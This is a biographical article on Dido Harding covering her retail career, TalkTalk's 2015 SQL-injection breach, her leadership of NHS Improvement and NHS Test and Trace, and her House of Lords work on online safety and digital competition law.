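# Dido Harding: her career in business, the NHS and the House of Lords

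## Retail career, peerage, TalkTalk and the 2015 cyberattack

Dido Harding, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, is a British businesswoman and a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. She ran the telecoms company TalkTalk from 2010 to 2017, then chaired NHS Improvement, the body that oversaw NHS hospitals in England, and in 2020 took charge of England's Covid-19 contact-tracing service. Critics say she was given senior public roles after a serious security failure at TalkTalk and with no background in health, while her defenders cite her long experience running large organisations that serve the public.

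### Education and retail career

Harding read philosophy, politics and economics at Magdalen College, Oxford, and has an MBA from Harvard Business School. She joined the management consultancy McKinsey in 1988. In 1995 she became marketing director of the travel company Thomas Cook, and in 1998 she moved to the staffing firm Manpower and then to Kingfisher, which then owned the British high-street chain Woolworths. A year later she moved to Woolworths, where she was commercial director, according to myAgro, a West African farmers' savings enterprise on whose board she has served. A retail commercial director is usually responsible for the shops' stock and prices.

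The supermarket chain Tesco hired her in 2000 as commercial director for "added value" foods, roughly meaning prepared foods rather than raw ingredients, and later made her international support director. In 2007 she moved to its rival Sainsbury's to run the convenience stores. She joined the operating board in March 2008, according to Speakers for Schools' *Baroness Dido Harding*. Little of her work in these jobs was technical. At the House of Commons Health Committee's *Pre-appointment hearing for Chair of NHS Improvement* (2017), she called herself "a retailer by trade and background" and said that if she was good at anything, it was leading change in large organisations that deal with the public.

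### TalkTalk and the House of Lords

TalkTalk began as the home broadband and telephone business of Carphone Warehouse, a chain of mobile phone shops. In 2010 Carphone Warehouse split it off as a separate listed company, leaving shareholders with stock in both. Harding became TalkTalk's first chief executive, with Charles Dunstone, a founder of Carphone Warehouse, as chairman. The company had grown fast, partly through mergers, and it served its customers badly. Harding told the House of Commons Health Committee that it drew more complaints to Ofcom, the communications regulator, than the rest of the industry combined.

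While running TalkTalk, she campaigned for the government to split Openreach, which maintains Britain's main broadband network, from its owner, BT. She also worked with the heads of the other large internet providers to create Internet Matters, a non-profit that advises parents on keeping children safe online. She has since drawn on that experience in Lords debates.

Harding became a life peer, a member of the House of Lords whose title is held for life and not inherited, on 15 September 2014, and took her seat on 20 October. She sits with the Conservatives, as most peers sit with a party, while crossbench peers belong to no party group. Select committees carry out much of the detailed scrutiny in both Houses. These groups of MPs or peers take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. Harding has sat on select committees in the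 Lords and has also given evidence to select committees as a witness.

In July 2014 she joined the Court of the Bank of England, the Bank's governing board, where she chaired the remuneration committee and was later Deputy Chair. She has belonged to the Jockey Club, which owns Cheltenham and other British racecourses, since 2004. The Jockey Club lists her as Senior Steward, the chair of its main board, since July 2024. Racing TV's *Dido Harding convinced racing has positive future* (2024) gives the term as five years.

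### How the attackers got in

In October 2015 attackers stole customer records from TalkTalk by SQL injection. A website that keeps its records in a database sends the database commands in a language called SQL. Suppose that a page asks for an account number and pastes whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks of a ready-made command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE account = '...'`

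If a visitor types 12345, the database returns one record. But typing `' OR '1'='1` changes the command so that it requests every record where the account number is blank or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns the whole table. Programmers normally prevent this by sending the visitor's text separately, marked as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. Hern (2016) reported in *TalkTalk hit with record £400k fine over cyber attack* that security specialists had known about the technique for almost 20 years.

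The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took almost a year to investigate. Its chronology, *TalkTalk cyber attack*, traces the entry point to three web pages that TalkTalk had acquired in 2009 with the UK business of Tiscali, another internet provider. TalkTalk did not know the pages existed. According to the regulator's press release, *TalkTalk gets record £400000 fine for failing to prevent October 2015 attack* (2016), the company had not scanned the inherited systems for threats, so nobody had taken the pages down or made them safe.

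The law-firm blog Inside Privacy noted that the database behind those pages ran on outdated software that its supplier no longer supported. A bug in the software let an intruder bypass access restrictions. The supplier had issued a fix more than three and a half years before the attack, but TalkTalk had not applied it.

TalkTalk had also missed two chances to find the vulnerability. Attackers used SQL injection against the company on 17 July 2015 and again on 2–3 September. ISPreview (2016), a news site about internet providers, described the July attack as successful. TalkTalk did not respond to either attack because it was not monitoring the pages. This is probably the most damaging of the ICO's findings. The company had three months in which ordinary monitoring would have led it to the pages, even if a business assembled from mergers might plausibly lose track of a few old ones.

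The ICO had audited TalkTalk, with the company's consent, in September 2014 and made some suggestions, but saw no reason to put it on a watch list. *Cyber Security* (2016), the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee's report on its inquiry into the attack, gives that date in one paragraph but puts the audit in 2015 in a later one.

The ICO dates the attack to 15–21 October. On Wednesday 21 October, staff noticed the network was running slowly. They identified SQL injection shortly after midday, and about an hour later TalkTalk replaced its websites with a holding page. Harding told the New Statesman that she returned from a lunch meeting to an emergency call with her executive committee, and that a ransom demand arrived in her inbox three or four minutes into the call.

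### From four million customers to 156,959

TalkTalk had about four million customers and at first could not tell whose records the attackers had accessed, so it treated all of them as potential victims. It then put the number at more than one million, according to SecurityWeek. After two weeks of investigation, it reduced the figure to 156,959, about four per cent of its customers, and the ICO adopted that number.

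The attackers obtained customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and email addresses. For 15,656 customers, they also obtained bank account numbers and sort codes. Silicon UK reports that they also took about 28,000 credit and debit card numbers, all partly obscured.

### Harding's statements and her case for speaking early

On Thursday 22 October the company reported the breach to the ICO and began warning customers, and Harding began giving press and broadcast interviews. Asked whether the stolen data was encrypted, she replied, "The awful truth is that I don't know." City A.M., a London business newspaper, called her responses naive. On 26 October she said that TalkTalk had suffered a "sequential attack", a term that puzzled specialists. One, Wim Remes, told The Register (2016), a technology news site, that she was most likely trying to say "SQL injection". The site called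 her comments after the breach "contradictory and confusing".

Harding's admission about encryption was honest, and the ICO's findings help explain it. If TalkTalk had lost track of the web pages and was not monitoring them, its chief executive could hardly have had reliable information about the data behind them within a day or two. But this also means that the lack of knowledge extended throughout the company she had led for five years.

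Later findings by the ICO cast doubt on some of what Harding told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 15 December 2015. According to The Register's *Cyber security buck stops with me, says Dido Harding* (2015), she said that the criminals had found "a needle in a haystack of haystacks", and that this was the first breach of TalkTalk's own systems because earlier ones had come through outside suppliers. The ICO described the attack as a common one with known defences, and found two earlier injection attacks, in July and September. Given the lack of monitoring, she may well not have known about those when she spoke.

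She told the committee that people were wrong to see encryption as a "silver bullet". She argued that TalkTalk's card numbers were safe because the company had "tokenised" them, blanking out the six middle digits. Specialists would usually call that masking, but it did protect the cards, since a thief cannot pay with an incomplete number. Her argument did not cover the names, birth dates and bank details that the attackers took in readable form.

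MPs also asked about Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that certifies basic security. TalkTalk was still seeking accreditation. Harding doubted that the scheme was a good enough benchmark and said that accreditation would not have fully prevented the attack. She may have been right, but the scheme requires prompt patching, and the ICO later identified an unpatched database as one of the failures.

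Her strongest defence is the decision to go public. She told the committee that by Thursday lunchtime she wanted to alert every customer. According to International Business Times' *TalkTalk hack*, she reasoned that free credit monitoring and a warning not to trust scam calls could make them safer. The Metropolitan Police, who wanted to catch the attackers, advised her to stay silent. She called that advice understandable, but after an afternoon of discussion TalkTalk overrode it and announced the attack at 10.30 that night.

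The business press thought Harding had spoken too soon, before she had facts to give. But Christopher Graham, then Information Commissioner, criticised TalkTalk for leaving customers uninformed until the day after the attack, according to Decision Marketing's *Coppers told TalkTalk to keep schtum over breach*. Warning every customer also worried some 3.8 million people whose records had not been stolen. The trade body techUK told MPs that fraudsters can trick customers by imitating the emails companies send after a breach.

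Harding has always stood by the decision to go public within a day. In 2017 she told the House of Commons Health Committee that she regretted the worry the publicity had caused, but that in the same position she would speak sooner, in the middle of the day and more calmly. The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which investigated the attack, largely agreed with her. It called the board's choice to go public so quickly unusual, and praised the company's "strong crisis management response" and Harding's leadership.

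TalkTalk was less prompt about other breaches in the same period. One customer told the committee that the company had taken more than 100 days to disclose a 2014 leak at a supplier. The ICO fined TalkTalk £1,000 for reporting a separate breach late. TalkTalk appealed, arguing that the 24-hour deadline normally ran from the end of its own investigation, but a tribunal rejected the appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *TalkTalk loses appeal at Information Tribunal*. The early warning in October 2015 therefore looks more like a decision Harding and her board made in a crisis than the company's usual practice.

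### The fine and the other costs

On 5 October 2016 the ICO fined TalkTalk £400,000, its largest penalty at the time and close to the legal maximum of £500,000. TalkTalk paid on 1 November, and an early-payment discount cut the fine to £320,000, about £2 for each customer whose details the attackers had accessed. The ICO concluded that TalkTalk had "for no good reason" neglected its defences although it had the money and staff to maintain them. Elizabeth Denham, who had succeeded Graham as Information Commissioner, said that cyber security "is not an IT issue, it is a boardroom issue".

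The attack cost TalkTalk far more than the fine did. The company raised its estimate of the cost from £35 million in December 2015 to £60 million by February 2016, while The Register's *Ex-TalkTalk chief grilled by MPs on suitability to chair NHS Improvement* (2017) gave £42 million. The usual figure for customers lost is 95,000, but SecurityWeek gives more than 100,000, possibly because it counts everyone who left in the period, not only those whose departure the company attributed to the attack.

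TalkTalk maintained that its openness had helped the company. In its 2016 annual report, quoted in Business Insider's *Businesses hacked in the same way TalkTalk was could face 'significant fines'*, it said that customers were on average more willing to trust it than before the attack, though that average excludes people who had already left.

TalkTalk had at first resisted letting customers leave, and its position on termination fees drew complaints. Harding assured MPs that anyone who lost money as a direct result of the attack could end their contract early. This concession was narrow, since the committee heard from people defrauded by scammers after earlier leaks at TalkTalk's suppliers but received no evidence of any loss directly traceable to the October attack. ITPro's *ICO fines TalkTalk £100k for data breach* reported that the ICO fined the company a further £100,000 over one of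 those supplier leaks, in which staff at the contractor Wipro had improper access to 21,000 customers' details.

English courts later convicted several young men over the attack. In November 2018 the Old Bailey jailed two of them, one for twelve months and the other for eight.

### Who should answer for security

The committee opened its December 2015 hearing by asking who had been responsible for security at TalkTalk. Harding apologised to customers and said she was "accountable and responsible", both before the attack and since, as quoted by the podcast Darknet Diaries. Pressed on who did the work day to day, she said that a security team set policy and ran audits, the technology department built systems to comply, and the operations department handled the human side, such as passwords and call-centre rules. She said a telecoms company could not make its director of security solely responsible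 for security.

The committee objected to that arrangement in its June 2016 report. It accepted that ultimate responsibility lies with the chief executive, but observed that chief executives very rarely resign over an attack. If a chief executive claims all the responsibility and then keeps the job, it can mean that nobody is penalised, and the MPs warned against using the position to "diffuse or avoid responsibility elsewhere". They wanted every company to give day-to-day responsibility to one named person, such as the head of security, who would be overseen by the board and could be fully sanctioned if the company had not protected itself. They also recommended tying part of the chief executive's pay to effective security.

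The Register put Harding's earnings for the previous year at £2.8 million. TalkTalk awarded her a £220,000 bonus for the year to March 2016, which included the attack, and she gave the bonus to charity.

The ICO had already fined three organisations after SQL injection attacks, and the MPs thought those cases should have served as a warning. They wrote that companies trading online could no longer claim ignorance of the risk, and asked for escalating fines when a firm falls victim to a "plain vanilla" attack of this kind. They were more cautious about TalkTalk itself, but noted that it had rehearsed for emergencies and never for a cyberattack on this scale.

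But the committee reported nearly four months before the ICO did, and it said that final judgement on the cause would have to wait for a review that TalkTalk had commissioned from the accountants PwC. Its praise for Harding therefore covers what she did from 21 October onwards. The ICO's evidence about the years before that, when the pages were forgotten and the software went unpatched, is much less favourable to the company she ran.

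### Departure

Harding announced in February 2017 that she would step down, saying she wanted to concentrate on public service, and she left in May. At the Health Committee hearing that October, the Labour MP Ben Bradshaw told her that TalkTalk's share price had dropped 30 per cent at the time of the attack and had risen 10 per cent on the news that she was leaving. He said a cynic might conclude that she could no longer succeed at the top of the private sector and wanted a comfortable government appointment.

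She answered by citing results from her whole tenure. She said that complaints about TalkTalk's broadband and television had fallen below BT's by the time she left, that the company had doubled in value, and that an investor who bought in at the start would have done better than the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. These were her own figures, and they do not settle Bradshaw's point, since a company can do well over seven years and still suffer badly from one of them. When she gave this answer, she was the government's choice to chair NHS Improvement.

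## NHS Improvement and NHS Test and Trace

### Chair of NHS Improvement

The government formed NHS Improvement in 2016 from the regulator Monitor and the NHS Trust Development Authority. It monitored the finances and performance of the trusts that run England's hospitals, and could put a failing trust into special measures, a regime of closer supervision and outside help. Harding became chair in October 2017. She led the board, while a chief executive ran the organisation from day to day.

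The House of Commons Health Committee, which had questioned her about TalkTalk before the appointment, recommended that she leave the Conservative group in the Lords and sit as a crossbencher. Party groups expect their members to vote with them, and the chair of a health regulator may have to give ministers unwelcome advice. Harding refused and kept the post. Her refusal mattered more in 2020, when a Conservative government gave her a much larger job without advertising it.

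From 2019, NHS Improvement shared its management with NHS England, the body that funds and plans most health services. Harding led work on the *Interim NHS People Plan*, published that June, which dealt with staff shortages and working conditions.

### The call of 5 May 2020

Prime Minister Boris Johnson telephoned Harding on 5 May 2020 and asked her to lead what was then called the Test and Trace Taskforce. The government announced her appointment two days later. In sworn evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) on 28 May 2025, she said she had understood the job to be temporary and operational, with policy left to ministers. She thought her retail background suited it because testing and tracing was "fundamentally an enormous logistics exercise". She took no pay for the role beyond her salary from NHS Improvement.

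The extent of Harding's responsibility for NHS Test and Trace is disputed. Ollie Munn, a Cabinet Office official, told the Inquiry that she was the person responsible for it. The next day, she replied that she was accountable for running the service, but that ministers set the strategy, a senior civil servant was accountable for the money and she had no spending authority of her own. At TalkTalk, she had claimed full responsibility. Her narrower claim about Test and Trace is reasonable for someone working inside a government department, though she reported to the Prime Minister until December 2020, and from 22 September the service could award contracts of up to £150 million.

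### The High Court on her appointments

In August 2020 Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, also appointed Harding interim executive chair of the National Institute for Health Protection, again without open competition. The new body was to combine Test and Trace with Public Health England's infectious-disease work, and became the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) in 2021.

The Runnymede Trust, a racial equality think tank, and the Good Law Project, which campaigns through litigation, went to court over this and other pandemic appointments. In February 2022 the High Court upheld one part of the Runnymede Trust's case. It declared that Hancock had not complied with the public sector equality duty when deciding how to appoint Harding to the new institute and Mike Coupe, a former head of Sainsbury's, as director of testing. The duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect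 equality. The declaration did not cover Harding's original appointment to Test and Trace.

The Good Law Project's claim failed entirely. The judges held that the organisation had no standing to bring the case, found no evidence that personal or political connections had secured the appointments, and rejected a claim of indirect discrimination. They faulted the minister's process but made no finding about whether Harding was fit for the work.

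The case also revealed that Harding got the telephone call after officials had drawn up a shortlist of people to approach. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she first learned of the shortlist from the judgment.

### From test to isolation

NHS Test and Trace began on 28 May 2020, three weeks after Harding's appointment. Much of its testing operation already existed. According to a government statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the first Lighthouse laboratory, one of a set of large national testing centres, opened on 9 April, and Royal Mail and Amazon began delivering home tests that month.

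Someone with symptoms booked a test online or by telephone and took a swab at a test site or at home. A laboratory then checked the swab for the virus's genetic material using PCR. If the result was positive, the person listed everyone they had been close to over the previous two days, either on a web form or in a call with a contact tracer. The service then told those contacts to stay at home, at first for 14 days. The government's scientific advisers said that about 80 per cent of contacts would have to isolate for the system to work well.

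Testing reduces the spread of the virus only if people stay at home as a result, and in 2020 the service had little power over whether they did.

When Harding arrived, England had 290 trained contact tracers in its local and regional public health teams, and the plan was to have 15,000. Most of the others worked for a national call centre and were still being trained as the launch approached. Council leaders told Harding in her first week that they felt shut out, so she recruited Tom Riordan, chief executive of Leeds City Council, to involve local authorities. By her figures, the service spent £1.8 billion in 2020–21 on local tracing, outbreak control and isolation support, and £900 million on national contact tracing. She conceded that, with hindsight, the service should have shifted to local teams earlier.

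She was similarly frank about "backward" tracing, which looks further into the past to find where a person caught the virus and who else may have caught it there. The service added this, but she said it was "undoubtedly too slow" in doing so.

### The app

A smartphone app was meant to identify contacts that people could not name, such as strangers on a bus. The NHS's technology unit tested the first version on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. The app used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other and sent the records to a central database once a user reported symptoms. Apple restricts what apps can do with Bluetooth while a phone is locked, and in trials the app detected only about 4 per cent of nearby iPhones.

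On 18 June the government dropped its contact-tracing app for a system that Apple and Google had designed together. Each phone keeps its own list of encounters and checks it against anonymous codes from people who have tested positive, so the government never holds a record of who met whom. The new app launched in England and Wales on 24 September, nearly four months after the tracing service.

### The autumn shortage of tests

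In September 2020 people with symptoms could not book a test, or were offered one many miles away. Harding told MPs that month that nobody had expected such a large rise in demand. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, later found that the service had not planned for a sharp increase when schools and universities reopened. There had been a warning in Scotland, where schools go back in mid-August. Harding told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that infections there had risen after schools returned.

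In her evidence to the Inquiry, Harding put more of the blame on the Treasury and the Cabinet Office. She said they took too long to approve the expansion of testing in June and July, when many people in government wanted to believe that the pandemic was over. She described senior staff sending frightened emails at midnight because they could not get decisions. The service needed new laboratories to reach its target of 500,000 tests a day by the end of October, up from 200,000 at the end of May. The first four Lighthouse laboratories had all opened in April, but the next one, at Newport in Wales, should have opened in August and did not open until 5 October.

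This account is plausible, and the larger spending powers the service won in late September support it. But she also acknowledged that inexperience in her own team might have caused some of the delay, and that global competition for equipment slowed the construction of every new laboratory.

Scientists told the Inquiry that the government had ignored existing laboratory capacity. Professor McNally thought a university laboratory could have reached 3,000 to 4,000 tests a day, and about 40 universities had links to medical schools. Sir Paul Nurse of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, thought his institute could have managed 10,000 with support. Harding answered that each extra laboratory adds another set of deliveries, data links and quality checks, so it made sense to build the biggest ones first. These estimates partly support her argument, since 40 universities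 at McNally's rate would have supplied 120,000 to 160,000 tests a day, which would have been very useful in the spring but far short of the October target.

She said that by the end of 2020 only Denmark had more testing capacity than the UK. She presumably meant capacity per head, given Denmark's size.

### What it cost

Test and Trace spent £13.5 billion in the 2020–21 financial year, most of it on testing. Harding left five weeks into the next financial year, so that figure is much closer to what the service spent under her than the £37 billion people often say it cost. The £37 billion was its budget for the two years, roughly £22 billion for 2020–21 and £15 billion for 2021–22.

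The service's use of consultants drew the most criticism. In early 2021 it was using about 2,500 of them at an average of roughly £1,100 each a day, or £2.75 million a day in total. Lord Agnew, a minister at the Treasury and Cabinet Office, had queried a similar figure of £3 million a day in a letter of 10 December 2020. Harding told the Inquiry that the service had already taken all the civil servants and soldiers it could get. She said it tried to replace consultants with permanent staff over the summer, but "we didn't move the dial at all" because ministers kept adding tasks, and the number of consultants was much the same when she left.

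The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether public spending is good value for money, reported on the service twice in 2021. In March it found no clear evidence that Test and Trace had made a measurable difference to the course of the pandemic. It noted that ministers had justified the expense as a way to avoid another lockdown, but that England had since had two more. In October it concluded that the service had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission and letting people return towards normal life. It also criticised the service's continuing dependence on consultants.

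In 2025 Harding replied that the service's cost should be compared with the cost of lockdowns. She cited two modelling studies that found the service had shortened them, a benefit she put at well over £3 million a day. She also cited work by Oxford University and the accountants Ernst & Young that found the cost per test to be good value. These studies deserve some weight, but the service or its successor commissioned them, though Harding called them independent. Their results also depend on estimates of what would have happened without the service. The committee asked whether the service had met the aims ministers set for it, and on that question the evidence is against her.

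The Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in Leamington Spa, one of the larger investments, opened in June 2021, just after Harding left, and had closed by 2023. McNally called it an example of waste. Harding said it had been designed for cheap, high-volume screening after the pandemic, and that she regretted its closure.

### Isolation pay

Harding's most serious criticism of the government was about financial support for people told to stay at home. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that by June 2020 early feedback showed many people were avoiding tests because they feared the cost of isolating. National infection surveys suggested that the service was finding only a fairly small share of cases. She described an almost unused test site opposite a taxi rank, which she thought was in Birmingham. The drivers could not risk a positive result because they earned too much to claim benefits and still had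 to pay rent on their cars.

Harding wanted a payment modelled on the allowance for jury service, £64.95 a day. A contact isolating for 14 days would have received about £909. The scheme the government introduced at the end of September paid £500 in England, mostly to people on in-work benefits, and councils ran it under their own criteria. She thought the scheme was too narrow and too hard to find.

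She said that the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, rejected her proposals "at every opportunity from June onwards". She believed he opposed creating another welfare benefit on principle, and that no amount of data would have changed his mind. This is the account of someone who lost the argument, but she did set out a practical case for his position. If anyone named as a contact could claim, a person who tested positive might list 500 friends, and each would collect a payment. She accepted this was a real difficulty, but complained that the Treasury would not discuss ways round it.

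In her written statement she said that if more of the budget had gone on isolation support, "I strongly suspect that fewer would have died". Nottingham Trent University's *Financial support and self-isolation* (2026) supports her premise that money affected whether people isolated. It reports that Richard Machin, a social policy academic who gave evidence to the Inquiry, also identified financial hardship as a significant barrier to isolating. The service underspent its budget by billions, so the money was available.

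Meanwhile Johnson had announced Operation Moonshot, a plan to test the entire population. Harding was sceptical of the aim of testing everyone twice in a fortnight, which would have needed about 10,000 test sites when the service was struggling to open 1,000. She called the plan a distraction, though she credited it with speeding up the search for cheap rapid tests. She agreed, when asked, that the government had put Moonshot ahead of support for people isolating.

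She also thought the first test sites were in the wrong places. Two of them, the car park of Boots' head office in Nottingham and Chessington World of Adventures, a theme park south-west of London, were accessible only by car. The government had chosen both before she was appointed. She said that next time the first sites should be in community halls in places like Tower Hamlets, a poor and densely populated part of east London. Johnson and Sunak had instructed her to build for scale, but she now believed the service should have started with the people who would find it hardest to use.

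### The Module 7 report

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, covers all four UK nations from January 2020 to 28 June 2022. Harding ran only the English service, and for only a year of that period, so criticism of "the system" is not necessarily criticism of her.

According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry found the country badly underprepared and the measures costly. British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020, but the country lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, so the government stopped widespread community testing by March. Policymakers could no longer tell how fast the virus was spreading. This happened before Harding's appointment and is consistent with her evidence that she had found no ready-made plan for a national service.

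The Inquiry also made findings about the period when she was in charge. It found that a lack of financial and practical support had made people less likely to isolate, which is close to what she had told it, and that the apps available from September 2020 were hard to use for people with little access to technology. Its nine recommendations include a single UK-wide system with reliable financial support, local support plans and better data collection.

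The Association of Directors of Public Health, which represents the officials who lead public health work in local councils, was particularly concerned about data. It said that poor access to real-time figures had made it extremely hard to tell locally whether measures were working (De Souza, 2026, *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*). The association welcomed a UK-wide system but wanted councils and community groups to help design it, a point councils had also put to Harding in May 2020.

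Bereaved families were harsher. Before publication, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK said that the system had cost lives and called for those responsible to be held accountable. McNicholls Vale reported in *Covid group receive "most disappointing report to date"* (2026) that the leaders of another Covid group, in Wales, had expected the Inquiry to examine at least three critical failures there. Harding and the families' group agree that the lack of isolation support probably led to deaths, but she attributes the decision on support to the Chancellor, while the group also blames the system she led.

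At the end of Harding's evidence in 2025, the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, thanked her for taking on a huge task and putting herself "in the firing line". This was a courtesy to a witness, and the Inquiry did not publish its findings until eighteen months later.

### Leaving the NHS posts

Harding's year at Test and Trace ended on 7 May 2021. Some accounts say April, probably because her successor, Jenny Harries, formally took over on 1 April, when the UK Health Security Agency was established. Harries took on the operational role on 7 May, and the agency became fully operational that October.

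In June 2021 Harding applied to become chief executive of NHS England, the most senior management job in the health service. The post went in July to Amanda Pritchard, NHS England's chief operating officer, who had been chief executive of NHS Improvement under Harding. Harding stepped down as chair of NHS Improvement in October 2021 after four years, nine months before the organisation was merged into NHS England.

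## Online safety and competition law in the House of Lords

Harding spoke on digital regulation in the Lords while she chaired NHS Improvement, and it became her main subject there after she left the NHS. She has consistently argued that technology companies will not regulate themselves, and that regulators need clear powers and some independence from ministers.

### Committees

*Baroness Harding of Winscombe*, a page on the parliamentary tracking site TheyWorkForYou, lists her as a member of the Economic Affairs Committee from 27 June 2017 to 19 January 2022. Her membership spanned her year at Test and Trace and all her time at NHS Improvement. She was also on the Finance Bill Sub-Committee from 23 July 2021 to 9 February 2022.

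On 19 January 2022 she moved to the Communications and Digital Committee, where she stayed until 30 January 2025. According to UK Parliament's *Baroness Harding of Winscombe*, she joined the Industry and Regulators Committee the same day and is still a member. That committee scrutinises the regulators whose powers she had debated for several years.

### The children's data code

Harding co-sponsored the amendment that created the Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets standards for how online services handle children's personal data. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who chairs the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, moved the amendment on 11 December 2017, during debates on the Data Protection Bill.

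The amendment required the Information Commissioner to write standards for any service "likely to be accessed by children". Kidron explained that the Commissioner would have to decide, for example, whether children's accounts should be private by default and whether a service had good reason to collect a child's home address. The Commissioner would also have to examine design features whose only purpose is to keep users online. The Commissioner would have to take breaches of the code into account when enforcing data protection law, though a breach would not be an offence in itself. UK Government's *Children to be given extra protection online* put the maximum fine at £18 million or 4 per cent of global turnover.

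Harding said the code would change companies' behaviour only if it had "teeth", according to the Hansard record republished by Parallel Parliament (2017). She asked what powers the code would give the Commissioner and whether the ICO had enough resources to consult properly. Fourteen months earlier, the ICO had fined TalkTalk over the 2015 breach.

The code became law through the Data Protection Act 2018. Kidron has since credited it with several changes at large companies. TikTok made under-16s' accounts private by default and turned off their direct messages, and Google stopped showing children adult apps in its store. Kidron is not a neutral judge of her own code, but these changes can be checked.

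In January 2025 the Lords heard that the ICO had a poor record of enforcing the code, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), so Harding had been right to ask about enforcement. The Lords later agreed an amendment from Kidron and the government that requires services to consider children's greater need for protection when they design their data processing, according to 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code*.

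### The 2019 case for a digital authority

In 2019 the Lords Communications Committee recommended a new statutory body, the Digital Authority, to coordinate regulation of the digital world. The government preferred to leave the work with several regulators under a "digital charter" run from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

Harding backed the committee on 12 June 2019, arguing mainly from her business experience. She said she had tried both spreading digital specialists around a company and putting them in one team. She thought a traditional business needed the single team, at least for a time, because the skills were scarce and the problems overlapped. The comparison is limited because a chief executive can break up a team once it has done its job, while abolishing a statutory regulator takes an Act of Parliament.

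In the speech, published in Parallel Parliament's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report) Debate* (2019), she also argued that the department was being asked to act as "poacher and gamekeeper", attracting technology investment while protecting the public from its effects. This argument has lasted better than her other one. She also warned that the industry lobbied with "one unified thought process", and feared it would get the children's code weakened.

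The government gave responsibility for online safety to Ofcom instead of setting up the authority. By July 2023 Harding was describing Ofcom as an "extraordinarily powerful single regulator".

### App stores and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media services and search engines to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and Ofcom enforces it. When the Bill reached the Lords, Harding asked for three structural changes, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*. She wanted serious consequences for named senior managers, since fines alone had not changed behaviour in financial services. She thought the Bill gave ministers too much power to alter Ofcom's codes, and she wanted it to cover app stores.

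She introduced her app-store amendments on 25 April 2023. They would have required the stores to assess the risks to children and take proportionate steps, such as checking ages, to keep the most harmful material away from them. She said Apple's and Google's stores together accounted for more than 98 per cent of downloads of social media and similar apps.

Harding asked peers to imagine Sainsbury's deciding that alcohol was suitable for 17-year-olds while Tesco chose 18, with the government unable to intervene. She said Apple's store rated pornography apps as suitable from 17. In the same debate, Lord Bethell, another Conservative, made the better-known comparison with a corner shop that must ask for proof of age before selling cigarettes or pornography, according to Parallel Parliament's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2023).

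Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat who had worked for Facebook for ten years, raised the most serious objection. Apple and Google compete with many of the apps they sell, so if the law made them judge safety, Apple might decide that WhatsApp was unsafe and its own iMessage was safe. Harding replied that the stores were already rating and blocking apps indiscriminately. In her opening speech she had said that small developers feared the same abuse, which she thought was a reason for regulation. Her reply addresses what the stores already do better than it addresses Allan's worry, because a legal duty could still give a store a respectable excuse for blocking a rival.

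Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister, refused the amendments. He said they would delay Ofcom's work and add little protection, since the apps themselves would have duties to children and Ofcom could make stores remove apps that broke the rules.

By July the government had changed its position and proposed that Ofcom report on children's use of app stores two to three years after the child safety duties took effect. The Secretary of State could then impose duties on the stores if they posed a material risk of significant harm to children. Harding welcomed this and did not force a vote on her own version, according to Parallel Parliament (2023). The government's provisions became law, so the Act put no immediate child-safety duty on app stores but allowed ministers to add one without a new Act.

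Harding wanted the same arrangement for academic researchers who need data from the platforms. The government offered guidance from Ofcom, and she asked why there was no reserve power to use against companies that ignored it.

### Size, risk and addictive design

Other peers wanted to exempt small services from parts of the Bill. Baroness Fox of Buckley, who sits outside the party groups, warned that the paperwork could destroy community websites and start-ups. Harding agreed that a small company's risk assessment should suit its size, but opposed exemptions because technology companies grow fast. She compared them to skyscrapers, which are almost impossible to make safe once they have been built on bad foundations.

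She again drew on her retail career to support Kidron, who wanted the child-safety duties to cover any service that children were likely to use. The Bill applied them only where a service had, or was likely to attract, a "significant number" of children. When Harding was commercial director of Woolworths, a new head of toys told her that an own-brand toy had nearly killed a child, and said it was "only one child". She told him to withdraw the toy immediately. Parkinson kept the government's wording, which he said had a clearer legal meaning.

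The longest disagreement was over whether a service's design alone can harm children. Harding and Kidron wanted the Bill to recognise that features such as endless scrolling could be addictive whatever a child was watching. Harding recalled that as a marketing director she had tried to hold customers' attention with leaflets and letters, and said digital companies had since turned this into a behavioural science.

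Parkinson said that a design choice "does not in isolation harm a user", and that the harm came when an algorithm pushed harmful content, perhaps repeatedly. Harding interrupted to ask whether he accepted that there could be harm without content, according to Parallel Parliament. The government had already lost a vote on one of Kidron's amendments on the subject, but both sides supported a new opening clause that made "safe by design" services an aim of the Act.

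### The digital markets Act

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 deals with the market power of the largest technology companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, can give a company "strategic market status" for five years if the company has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The CMA can then set rules for how that company treats customers and competitors.

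Harding declared an interest when the Lords examined the Bill in early 2024, because her husband, then MP for Weston-super-Mare, had been closely involved with it in the Commons. Her main concern was that technology companies would cause delays by challenging the CMA in court at every stage. She said people at TalkTalk used to joke that BT's regulatory strategy was to "walk backwards slowly", and she expected the technology companies to do the same.

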